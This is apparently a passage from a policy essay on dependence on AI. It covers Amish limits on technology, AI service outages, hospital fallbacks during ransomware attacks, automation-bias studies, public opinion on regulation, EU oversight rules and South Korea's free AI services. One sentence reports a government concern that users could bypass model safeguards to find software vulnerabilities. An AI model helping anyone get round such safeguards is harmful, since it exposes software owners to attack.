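The most important evidence is missing. No study seems to have measured AI use, income and unaided skill in the same people over several years. Nobody seems to have compared students at schools that limit AI with similar students elsewhere, or checked whether rich families keep paying for human tutors as chatbots improve. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* leaves open whether students from poorly resourced backgrounds develop less productive ways of relying on AI. Pew could help answer these questions fairly cheaply by giving some of the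 teenagers in its next survey a short test to take without a chatbot.

### The Amish

Amish communities are hard to fit into either prediction, because they limit technology by choice and mostly have the skills their way of life requires. More than 400,000 Amish, members of a traditional Christian movement, live in North America. The United States has about 2,600 Amish churches, and each makes its own decisions about technology, according to Erik German's New York Magazine article, excerpted by QOSHE as *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026).

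The Amish judge a device by whether it would weaken the community or draw it into the society around it, and do not regard technology itself as evil, as Elizabethtown College's *Technology* explains. Most groups refuse mains electricity but accept batteries, and refuse to own cars but hire drivers. Peaceful Societies, a university website, summarises Jameson Wetmore's research on how church councils discuss each new device. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air from diesel engines, partly because, as one minister joked, nobody has worked out how to run a television on it.

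Communities sometimes redesign a device to fit their rules. Lindsay Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a settlement where about 100 building crews left for work each day and needed to make calls. The crews used the "black-box phone", a landline handset that connects to the mobile network and plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It can't send texts or go online, it is awkward to carry, and the crew shares it, so other people can hear the calls.

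Rules like these only partly keep AI out, because many of them restrict devices and people can reach AI through an old one. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* describes how Lewis Wengerd, whose church bans smartphones, researched an excavating machine by calling ChatGPT from his flip phone. Such users are rare, though. Marcus Yoder, a historian, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County, Ohio, are online and that under 10% of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that is fewer than 2,000 people.

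Self-reliance on this scale takes a lot of organisation. *Sharing the Load* (Rohrer and Dundes, 2016) reports interviews with 11 Amish adults in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, about paying for medical care without commercial insurance. Church members give alms for those who can't pay. About 30% of the county's Amish also belonged to Amish Hospital Aid, which was run by unpaid members, charged $125 a month per adult and covered 80% of major bills. The law also helps by exempting the Amish from the requirement to buy health insurance and many of them from Social Security tax. Lacking AI does not by itself give a poor village arrangements like these.

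The Amish pay their medical bills collectively but get their care from ordinary hospitals. Their formal schooling usually ends at seventh or eighth grade, so the community trains its own carpenters but not its own radiologists. If the local hospital's staff could no longer read an X-ray without software, an Amish patient would be as vulnerable to an outage as any other patient, even if he had never used a computer. Ems also lists limited medicine, strict gender roles and the shunning of people who leave among the costs of Amish life.

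The Amish also depend on outsiders for equipment, including shop tools, gas grills and some farm machinery. Allen Hoover, a Mennonite (a member of a related church), sells plain communities a computer that has no internet connection and runs on free software that outsiders wrote. It handles accounts, invoices and spreadsheets, so an Amish business may be self-reliant in woodwork but dependent on a computer for its bookkeeping.

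Above all, the Amish need customers. Most Amish people no longer farm, as the historian Steven Nolt notes in McDowell News' *Beyond the Barn*, and many men work in carpentry and construction. Ems met a furniture maker whose buyers had started ordering online. The furniture maker kept their business by using a service that turns emails into faxes. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, uses ChatGPT at work. He says in Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors".

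*The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) describes Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, rabbis who take a harder line and see AI as a threat to the whole social fabric. Selective acceptance is hard to maintain, because one exception leads to another. In The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (2026), Hoover says some communities grew dissatisfied with his restricted machines, built their own and gradually began using the internet. He says it is getting harder to earn a living without a connection, and he expects the Amish of Lancaster County to split over smartphones.

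## What happens when the AI service stops

The harm caused by relying on AI depends partly on how often the service stops, how long it is unavailable and how much warning users get. A technical fault usually lasts minutes or hours, but a severed cable can take weeks to repair, and a price rise may never be reversed. A supplier can also go bankrupt, or a government can order it to switch a model off. During an hour's outage, a clinic has only the staff already on shift, but if it loses its software for good, it at least has time to hire or train someone.

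### Faults and severed lines

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed at about the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT from 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific Time, and a second spell of errors followed later; Claude recovered by 9:16, and parts of Grok were down for about three and a half hours. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States alone, though most people who lose a service presumably don't complain.

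Outages of a single service are common, but Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual to lose all three together. Simultaneous outages matter because a second provider is the obvious fallback. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?*, which relies largely on user reports, lists 17 Claude incidents in the year to late August 2026, lasting just under 14 hours in total, or 0.16% of the time. If two services each failed that often, and independently, both would be down together for about 80 seconds a year. A ten-minute overlap would equal more than seven years of that expected shared downtime.

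The outages may have been connected. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said its computing centre in Memphis had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Anthropic blamed its outage on an unspecified infrastructure problem. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, but a clinic that pays for two AI services can't easily tell whether both run in the same building.

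ChatGPT had a longer outage in June 2025. OpenAI traced it to a routine software update that cut many of its servers off from the network. At the peak, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. The worst period ran from 2 to 8 a.m. in California, which is 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. in London, so it covered much of the European working day while most Californians were asleep. The repair was slowed because OpenAI's engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers.

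Outages can also cause people to lose work. During a Claude outage on 29 September 2026, Anthropic warned in *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) that some messages from the previous hour might not have been saved. It also asked signed-in users not to sign out, because many could not get back in.

Recovering from an outage can take far longer than fixing its cause. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers manually, one at a time. Companies that used the same product were disrupted on the same morning, as an AI provider's customers would be if its service stopped, although AI didn't cause this outage. Staff at some Indian airports wrote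 boarding passes by hand. Delta Air Lines had no such simple substitute for its crew-tracking software, and it cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

A power cut takes away AI and much else. Spain and Portugal lost electricity across the mainland at about half past twelve on 28 April 2025, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by early the next morning. Phone networks also failed as their batteries ran down. An AI model on a laptop would have worked until the laptop's battery died. Local models are a much better fallback when only the network fails. In March 2024, damage to four undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries, and repairs took weeks. A clinic with electricity and X-ray software on its own computer could have kept using it throughout.

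### Prices, bankruptcies and government orders

A price rise leaves the service running, but some customers can no longer afford it. In June 2025 the coding tool Cursor changed its $20 monthly plan from 500 fast requests to $20 worth of use at the prices of the underlying models. Some heavy users quickly exceeded that and got unexpected bills. Cursor apologised on 4 July and offered refunds. Its customers could switch to a rival tool or a cheaper model, as Easton could for its file summaries.

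Some suppliers disappear altogether. The start-up Humane sold the AI Pin, a wearable assistant that launched at $699. On 18 February 2025 it told owners that the device would stop connecting to its servers in ten days, after which it could do little more than report its battery level. In 2024 Los Angeles schools lost a student chatbot about three months after its launch, when its developer, AllHere, ran short of money and furloughed most of its staff. Neither product had been around long enough for many people to depend on it. More harm would follow if a firm that had supplied X-ray software to clinics for ten years collapsed, although clinics running the software on their own machines might be able to keep using an ageing version.

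Governments can also cut off access to AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). The government was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that rival models had it too.

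*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models were only three days old at the time. Hardly anyone can have lost a skill to them, and customers could go back to older Claude models. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists both among the models in service on 24 August, so the suspension lasted no more than about ten weeks. An order against a model that hospitals had used for years would be a much harder test of whether people could work without it.

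Italy provides the best evidence on what workers do when a government removes AI. Its data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. In the short term, less experienced Italian programmers wrote more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks.

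*Beyond Code* (2025) describes the overall effect of Italy's block as not significant, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) interprets the beginners' improvement as a sign that ChatGPT had been holding them back. These findings are reassuring about 2023 but are weak evidence about today. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, which gave people little time to lose their programming skills, and it was a much weaker programmer than current models. Some Italians probably also got round the block by connecting through another country.

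### What an outage costs in output

To see when these interruptions matter, suppose 100 workers each produce 1 unit a day without AI. Those who adopt AI produce 1.5 units with it, but they lose some skill, so they produce only 0.7 when it fails.

| AI users among 100 workers | Output on a normal day | Output in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 110 | 94 |
| 80 | 140 | 76 |
| 100 | 150 | 70 |

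With 80 users, an outage cuts output from 140 to 76. With 20 users it falls only from 110 to 94. But outages are rare, and the group with 80 users is well ahead the rest of the time. If AI is down for a share *p* of the time, a user produces this much on average:

1.5 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 1.5 − 0.8p

A user's average output falls below a non-user's 1 unit only if the service is down more than 62.5% of the time. Outage.Report recorded 0.16% downtime for Claude, and at that rate the group with 80 users would average 139.9 units. The tracker misses some incidents, but even 100 hours of downtime a year would lower the average only to about 139.3. If users lost all unaided skill and produced nothing in an outage, the break-even point would fall to 33%, still far more downtime than the big providers have had.

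Average output therefore gives no reason to keep people away from AI. Much of the lost work can also be done later. A firm that falls 64 units behind on Tuesday can catch up over the following days if its staff have some slack, and sending an invoice on Thursday instead does little harm.

The reason to keep some workers unaided is that some services must never fall below a minimum output. Suppose the 100 workers must produce at least 90 units every day. Each worker who uses AI lowers output during an outage by 0.3 units, so at most 33 can use it. The group then produces about 116 units on a normal day, which is 34 fewer than if everyone used AI, but it produces 20 more during an outage.

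Keeping a third of the workforce on AI and two-thirds off it is a wasteful way to meet that minimum. If all 100 workers used AI but did enough work by hand to keep their unaided output at 0.9, the group would also produce 90 units in an outage. If that practice took one working day in twenty, normal output would average 147 units. If it took two days in five, normal output would be 126, still more than the 116 from the split workforce. Nobody knows how much practice is needed, and it surely varies by task. But on these numbers, having AI users practise protects better against an outage than having people who never use AI, unless those people would have stayed away from it anyway.

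### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals are the clearest example of a service that must always meet a minimum level, and cyberattacks have repeatedly forced them back to paper. Ransomware attackers lock a hospital's computers and demand payment to unlock them. Staff can lose access to patient records, test results and scans for weeks. Losing these systems is worse than losing AI alone, so an AI outage in a hospital today would probably do no more harm than these attacks.

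The best estimate of deaths comes from Hannah Neprash and colleagues, who studied American patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, roughly 4 in 100 died there, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. This comparison is more convincing than one that includes new arrivals, because patients already in hospital can't choose another one.

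Neighbouring hospitals are disrupted too, because ambulances and patients go to them instead. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, a 2023 study of two neighbouring departments, found that the typical wait rose from 21 minutes to 31 while a nearby hospital group was under attack, and that the number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study of cardiac arrests outside hospital, in which the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near the attack. The numbers are small (4.5% is about one patient in 22), so the true fall could be much smaller. A fall is still plausible, because a few minutes matter so much in a cardiac arrest.

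The fallback can also use up scarce supplies. In June 2024 criminals launched a cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals could no longer match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O, the safest choice when there is no time to match. The National Health Service then had to appeal for type O donors across the country.

An earlier attack on the NHS, the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017, disrupted more than 80 English hospital organisations but did less damage overall. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found no significant change in total activity across the NHS that week. Directly infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, with emergency admissions down 4%. The damage may have been limited partly because the attack was short,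 since within hours a researcher found a way to stop it spreading.

The staff who still knew how to work on paper were mostly older. *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients* describes a survey of surgical trainees at an American trauma centre where the effects of an attack lasted two months. Trainees who were good with digital systems had trouble adapting to manual ones, and senior surgeons had to teach them while also treating patients. The hospital coped because it employed people who had trained before computers arrived. Many of the trainees had never worked on paper, so their difficulty was one of never-skilling.

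An hour-long AI outage would leave no time to teach younger hospital staff how to work without the software. A hospital that wants them to manage would have to teach them beforehand, print the forms in advance, and run some practice shifts without AI.

### Insurance by accident

Because AI use is so uneven, a country might have an unplanned reserve of people who can work without it. By Microsoft's measure, most working-age Americans still do not use AI, but they would be much less useful as a reserve if they lack the skills needed, as many do, or work in a different trade from the one that needs them.

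AI use varies with the kind of work people do. Suppose half of the 100 workers in the earlier example are accountants and half are builders, and that 40 of the accountants use AI but none of the builders do. In an outage, the accountants' output falls from 70 units to 38. If the 40 users were instead split evenly between the trades, each trade would produce 44 units during the outage. The country's total is 88 in both cases, so a national average would not show the greater shortage of accounting work in the first case, which the builders can't make up because they can't do the accountants' work.

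Where skilled people live also matters. A retired radiologist 300 miles from Easton can help during an AI outage if Easton can send her the images, but not if a severed cable caused the outage. Driving there would take longer than most outages last. In the United States, she would usually also need a licence from the state where the patient is.

Even a well-placed reserve may be too small, because an AI outage affects every customer at once. Suppose Easton and 19 other clinics each take 60 chest X-rays a day and rely on the same software. If it fails, reading the 1,200 images takes 12 radiologists, at 100 images a day each. At the average ratio for low- and middle-income countries, a country of ten million people has 19 radiologists, and they already have other work.

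The WannaCry attack is perhaps the best example of unaffected organizations serving as an unplanned backup. Most NHS hospitals escaped infection, and they did the same kind of work as the infected ones, with staff who had the same training. AI users and non-users would rarely be so similar in their work and training.

People who can still work without AI because they never had access to it are a kind of accidental insurance, which is more useful against slow failures than sudden ones. If a supplier went bankrupt or doubled its prices, employers would have months to hire these people and have them teach others. But this reserve of skilled people might be gone by then, since nobody is responsible for maintaining it. AI use spread so quickly among British undergraduates that a country relying on students who write their own essays would have had few such students left before anyone decided whether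 that mattered.

### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy deliberately maintains an older navigation skill in case GPS, the satellite navigation system, fails. Sailors used to find their position at sea by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. GPS is far more accurate and much easier to use, and by 2006 the Navy had stopped teaching the old method to new officers. It resumed teaching ships' navigators in 2011, and the Naval Academy brought the subject back in 2015, because an enemy might jam GPS signals or attack the system's computers.

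Navy officers still use GPS every day, but they also learn to navigate by the stars, like the users who practise in the output example. A fallback does not have to match what it replaces. A good navigator with a sextant can fix a position to within a mile or two, compared with a few metres for GPS. A mile or two is accurate enough in the middle of the Atlantic, but in a narrow strait she would need landmarks or radar.

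The Navy could start teaching celestial navigation again fairly easily because it had stopped for only about a decade, and some of its people still knew the method. The US Merchant Marine Academy had also kept teaching it, since its graduates need it for their licences to sail as officers on ocean-going ships. After forty years, far fewer people in either place might have known it. Besides knowing the method, a navigator needs an accurate clock, an almanac of star positions and a clear sky. The first lessons back at the Naval Academy took only a few hours, which is probably enough to understand the method but not to use it well on a rolling deck.

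The Navy also had advantages that a health ministry would lack. It employs its navigators, sets their training and bears the loss if a ship goes off course. A clinic's owner has less reason to pay for practice, because patients bear much of the harm and skilled staff can leave. A ministry would have to decide how many people in each region should be able to read an X-ray unaided, pay for their practice, and test them periodically with the software switched off.

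## How the division affects democratic control of AI

Democratic control of AI requires people who can tell when a system is wrong, enough people who care, and an election, regulator or court through which they can force a change. A country can have one of these without the others. Radiologists who know that a clinic's X-ray software misses cases can achieve little if nobody asks them. Voters who suspect that clinics like Easton rely too heavily on such software may object to the wrong thing if nobody can tell them when it fails.

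There are two opposed arguments that a split between people who depend on AI and people who don't would weaken this control. One puts the weakness in the dependent group:

1. People who rely on AI for a task lose the skill to check it, or never gain it.
2. People who can't check an answer accept it even when it is wrong.
3. People resist limits on a service they need.
4. Dependent people have enough votes or influence to get their way.

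The other argument puts it among people who do not use AI:

1. Judging AI takes experience of using it.
2. Non-users lack that experience.
3. Governments mostly listen to people who know and use AI, so non-users have little say even over decisions that affect them.

Both could be true at once. Neither applies to self-reliant people who use AI, and they should be the best judges of it.

### Noticing when AI is wrong

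*Automation bias* is accepting a machine's answer too readily. The clearest test of it in medicine is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

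Experience helped a lot, which supports the argument about dependent users. But the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these images wrong, so people who have a skill do not always use it. The study may overstate the problem, since a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust within weeks.

Doctors who first commit to an answer seem harder to sway. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. The AI led doctors to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer 31 times.

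Doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source backed the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source did. The numbers are small, and some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others. But citations are the usual remedy for unreliable chatbots, and here they may have made the AI's errors more persuasive.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias in only about 7% of cases, and were often reluctant to change their minds even when the AI was right. A clinic could copy this at almost no cost by having staff record their own reading before the software shows its score, but only if those staff can read an X-ray. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI answers more often, and that people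 defer more when an answer is harder to check.

Members of the general public who know a little about AI may be the most easily misled. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify things in a national security setting, with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too wary of it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

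This partly supports the argument about non-users, who did judge AI badly but erred towards caution. It also suggests that places which get AI late could enter the over-trusting stage as the cities leave it. The experiment compared different people at one time, though, so it doesn't show that anyone passes through these stages. Training might shorten them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy were better calibrated about AI than the public and less prone to automation bias, although the academy's careful selection of students may explain part of the difference.

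Voters can rely on experts to check X-rays, as they do to test medicines, provided those experts don't work for the AI supplier and their findings become public. Loss of skill among professionals is therefore a much bigger threat to democratic control than loss of skill among ordinary users. A country with only 19 radiologists would struggle to spare even two to audit the software its clinics use.

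### Wanting limits

If dependence made people defend AI, heavy users should want less regulation than light users. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports survey answers from 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it once to a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day.

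| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are far more hopeful about AI than non-users, but they support regulating it nearly as much. The 8-point gap in the second row falls just short of statistical significance by a rough calculation, though the survey found a similar gap in the spring. Heavy users were also the least likely to say that the government had done too much.

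Most Americans under 30 use chatbots, yet about half of them expect AI to harm society and only 14% expect it to help, according to Pew Research Center (2026). They are also more likely than older people to expect AI to be bad for them personally.

These surveys make premise 3 of the argument about dependent users look weak, but they don't test it properly. Heavy use is not the same as dependence, and people can favour regulation in general without giving anything up. A heavy user of AI might welcome safety tests but object strongly to a rule that took her assistant away one day a week. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest to testing a real limit. It found that people who used generative AI more were more opposed to banning AI systems that have experiences of their own. Hardly anybody relies on such a system today, so this finding supports the premise only mildly.

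A rule that made people practise without AI might get especially little support from the heavy users it was meant to help. In the Annenberg survey, 44% of heavy users expected AI to be good for education and skills, compared with 14% of non-users. Heavy users may be right about their own skills, but someone who thinks AI is improving her skills will see little point in a rule to protect them.

### Being heard

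Non-users know less about AI. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of non-users had heard little or nothing about it, compared with 9% of heavy users. In the spring, 42% of non-users weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, compared with 28% of heavy users. But most non-users knew they wanted more regulation, which is enough to base a vote on.

About half of American adults never use a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center. (Annenberg counted only 21% of adults as non-users because it asked about any interaction with AI.) Among people aged 65 and over, who vote at high rates, about three-quarters never use a chatbot. Most non-users choose not to use them. Six in ten called lack of interest a major reason, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. Such a group seems unlikely to be shut out of elections.

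They could more easily lose out between elections, when officials write the detailed rules and mostly hear from companies and specialists. A survey in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some idea of how much that would matter. In December 2025, the researchers showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random, so the difference in how often people chose each version shows how much the feature mattered to their choices.

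People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps on the proposals' other two features were about a quarter of that size. Support for regulating AI at all rose with education, income and knowledge of AI, while left-right ideology and trust in government made no difference. But people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a weaker preference than everyone else for safety over innovation, and a stronger preference for government over companies.

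If officials listen mainly to people like themselves, the rules will probably lean further towards innovation than the public wants. The two groups broadly agreed in the survey, though, so the distortion would be one of degree. The survey may also miss the people most at risk of exclusion, such as Indian villagers without phones, because Dynata, the company that ran it, recruits mostly online.

There is little evidence on how opinions differ by place. Neither survey separates urban from rural answers. Axios reported that rural Americans trust AI less, but nobody seems to have checked whether they also want stricter rules. So far, they have expressed their views most clearly on data centres.

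### Towns that host data centres

Unlike a telephone line, which also served the villages it ran through, a data centre need not serve the people next door. Its computers can answer requests from another continent, and its neighbours get the same chatbot as everyone else. But the building affects local electricity bills, land and pollution. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger about utility costs and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also describes a wish for local control.

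Host communities gain construction work, some permanent jobs and property tax. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets a large share of its revenue from taxing them. But Loudoun is a rich suburb of Washington, and many states have given part of the tax away. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research showing that the cost of Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is approaching a projected $3.3 billion. A Texas organiser told Ruddock that rural counties saw the same politicians closing schools for lack of money and "giving billions to data centers".

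On 3 November 2026, voters went against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) places the measures in ten states, while Ruddock counts thirteen. In Ohio, ten towns and villages voted to write limits on large data centres into their charters, several by more than 70%. Pro-AI campaign groups had spent millions on races around the country, with little success.

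Some of these places, including Pataskala, Granville and Sunbury, are within commuting distance of Columbus. Opposition is also almost as common among heavy AI users as among Americans overall. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61% of Americans between spring and summer 2026, and from 48% to 60% among heavy users. Heavy users lose very little by objecting, because their chatbot can still run from data centres elsewhere if their town bans them. The votes are therefore poor evidence that people would limit AI they rely on.

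Local votes are better at blocking individual data centres than at stopping the industry from building them. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex land for a large data centre known as Project Blue. The developer carried on outside the city limits with a design that used much less water. That was a real gain for the council, but the residents' electricity supplier still had a very large new customer. The same month St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, which gave the city time to write rules but did not apply to neighbouring towns. If enough places refuse, developers may build in counties too poor or disorganised to do the same.

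Georgia elects the commission that regulates its utilities, which can influence how much of the cost of new power stations falls on households, wherever the data centres are. Anger about bills helped Democrats win two of the commission's five seats in 2025 and a third in 2026, giving them control for the first time since 1996. A statewide pause on new data centres would be harder to avoid than a local one. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses, but neither has taken office yet.

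A town can decide whether to allow servers beside its school, but this gives residents no control over what the AI running on them does, including whether it marks the pupils' essays.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education. Providers must design these systems so that the person in charge can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

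None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and marking exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, which should include most X-ray software. Systems on sale before then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Commission can also relax Article 14 for products where other EU safety law gives equal protection.

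Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on "AI literacy", has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and users of AI to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any particular level. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones. The old wording was already vague, so the practical loss may be modest. The Commission must now publish practical examples, which could help more than the old duty did.

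A recital in the original law, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), lists democratic control among the purposes of AI literacy. But the law's literacy duty covers staff and others who operate AI for an organisation, not the voters who would exercise that control.

These rules would not ensure that there are people who can judge without AI. If Easton were in the EU, its nurse could become AI-literate by taking a course on the X-ray software, learning how often it misses tuberculosis and how to switch it off. She might well satisfy Article 14 too. But without being able to read an X-ray, she would have no good reason to override any particular score, and the law would give her little idea of when to stop the software.

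The Commission could partly close the gap in the guidelines it has to issue on Articles 14 and 26. For some high-risk uses, it could interpret "competence" to include doing the task unaided, with an occasional test. Applying that rule everywhere would keep the software out of clinics that have no one to read the images, where it does the most good. It would be better to require those clinics to have a radiologist elsewhere check a sample of their images.

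AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, are harder to oversee. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's oversight rules suit them badly, because companies build agents so that people need not watch each step. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk category. Even a skilled reviewer may be unable to tell where an agent went wrong if she sees only the final result.

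### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen largely by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. It suits the task of including non-users in decisions about AI well, because it gives them both seats and the information they lack.

Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. Sixty people drawn by lot met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for European policy. The panel came late, since negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act the previous December. In Britain, the eleven members of the public on the People's Panel on AI followed the events around the government's AI safety summit in November 2023. They recommended, among other things, giving citizens a central part in governing AI. Both groups could only advise, and neither seems to have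 changed a law.

If half of American adults never use a chatbot, a US citizens' assembly of 60 should include about 30 people who don't. A plain lottery would probably seat fewer, because people with no interest in AI are likely to turn down the invitation. Organisers already set quotas for age and education and could add one for AI use. They would also need independent experts who can do the work under discussion without AI. Otherwise, members would hear about AI's mistakes only from the companies that sell it.

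How a government responds to a citizens' assembly matters at least as much as who sits on it. Ireland's assembly on abortion had an effect because the government followed it with a referendum in 2018. The same process would suit the question of whether hospitals must keep staff who can work without AI. That question is narrow enough to explain in a weekend, and patients bear the risk of losing those staff whether or not they have ever used AI.

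## Programmes and proposals to guarantee access to AI

South Korea plans to open free AI services to all its residents, about 51 million people, on 15 December 2026. Other governments have mostly paid for narrower things, such as tools that guide people through official procedures, AI for civil servants and computing infrastructure, as 장 (2026) notes in *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*. The United States has several proposals for guaranteeing access to AI but no national programme.

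### What South Korea has promised

The AI for All programme is meant to offer a general chatbot for everyday questions, searches and drafting, and an agent for public services. The agent would find benefits a person may qualify for, check the conditions and apply on their behalf. According to *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026), the essential functions of both should be free, with no usage limits. Companies may charge for specialised or advanced features, or show adverts in them.

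Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will run competing services. SK Telecom and KT are phone companies, and Kakao owns the country's main messaging app. The science ministry picked the groups from six applicants in August (Nam (2026), in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*).

The companies plan different services under the common brand. SK Telecom's agent will make phone calls for its users. KT's will help people find public services, and KT is looking at ways for it to obtain official documents and submit applications. Kakao's trademark filing covers tax returns, bill payments and financial advice. Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*, adds that SK Telecom will close its existing chatbot based on foreign models.

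Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* that people will be able to reach the agents by messenger, phone call and text message. That could matter more than the lack of usage limits to an older person with a basic phone, who has probably never come close to the limit on a free chatbot.

### Chips, quotas and running costs

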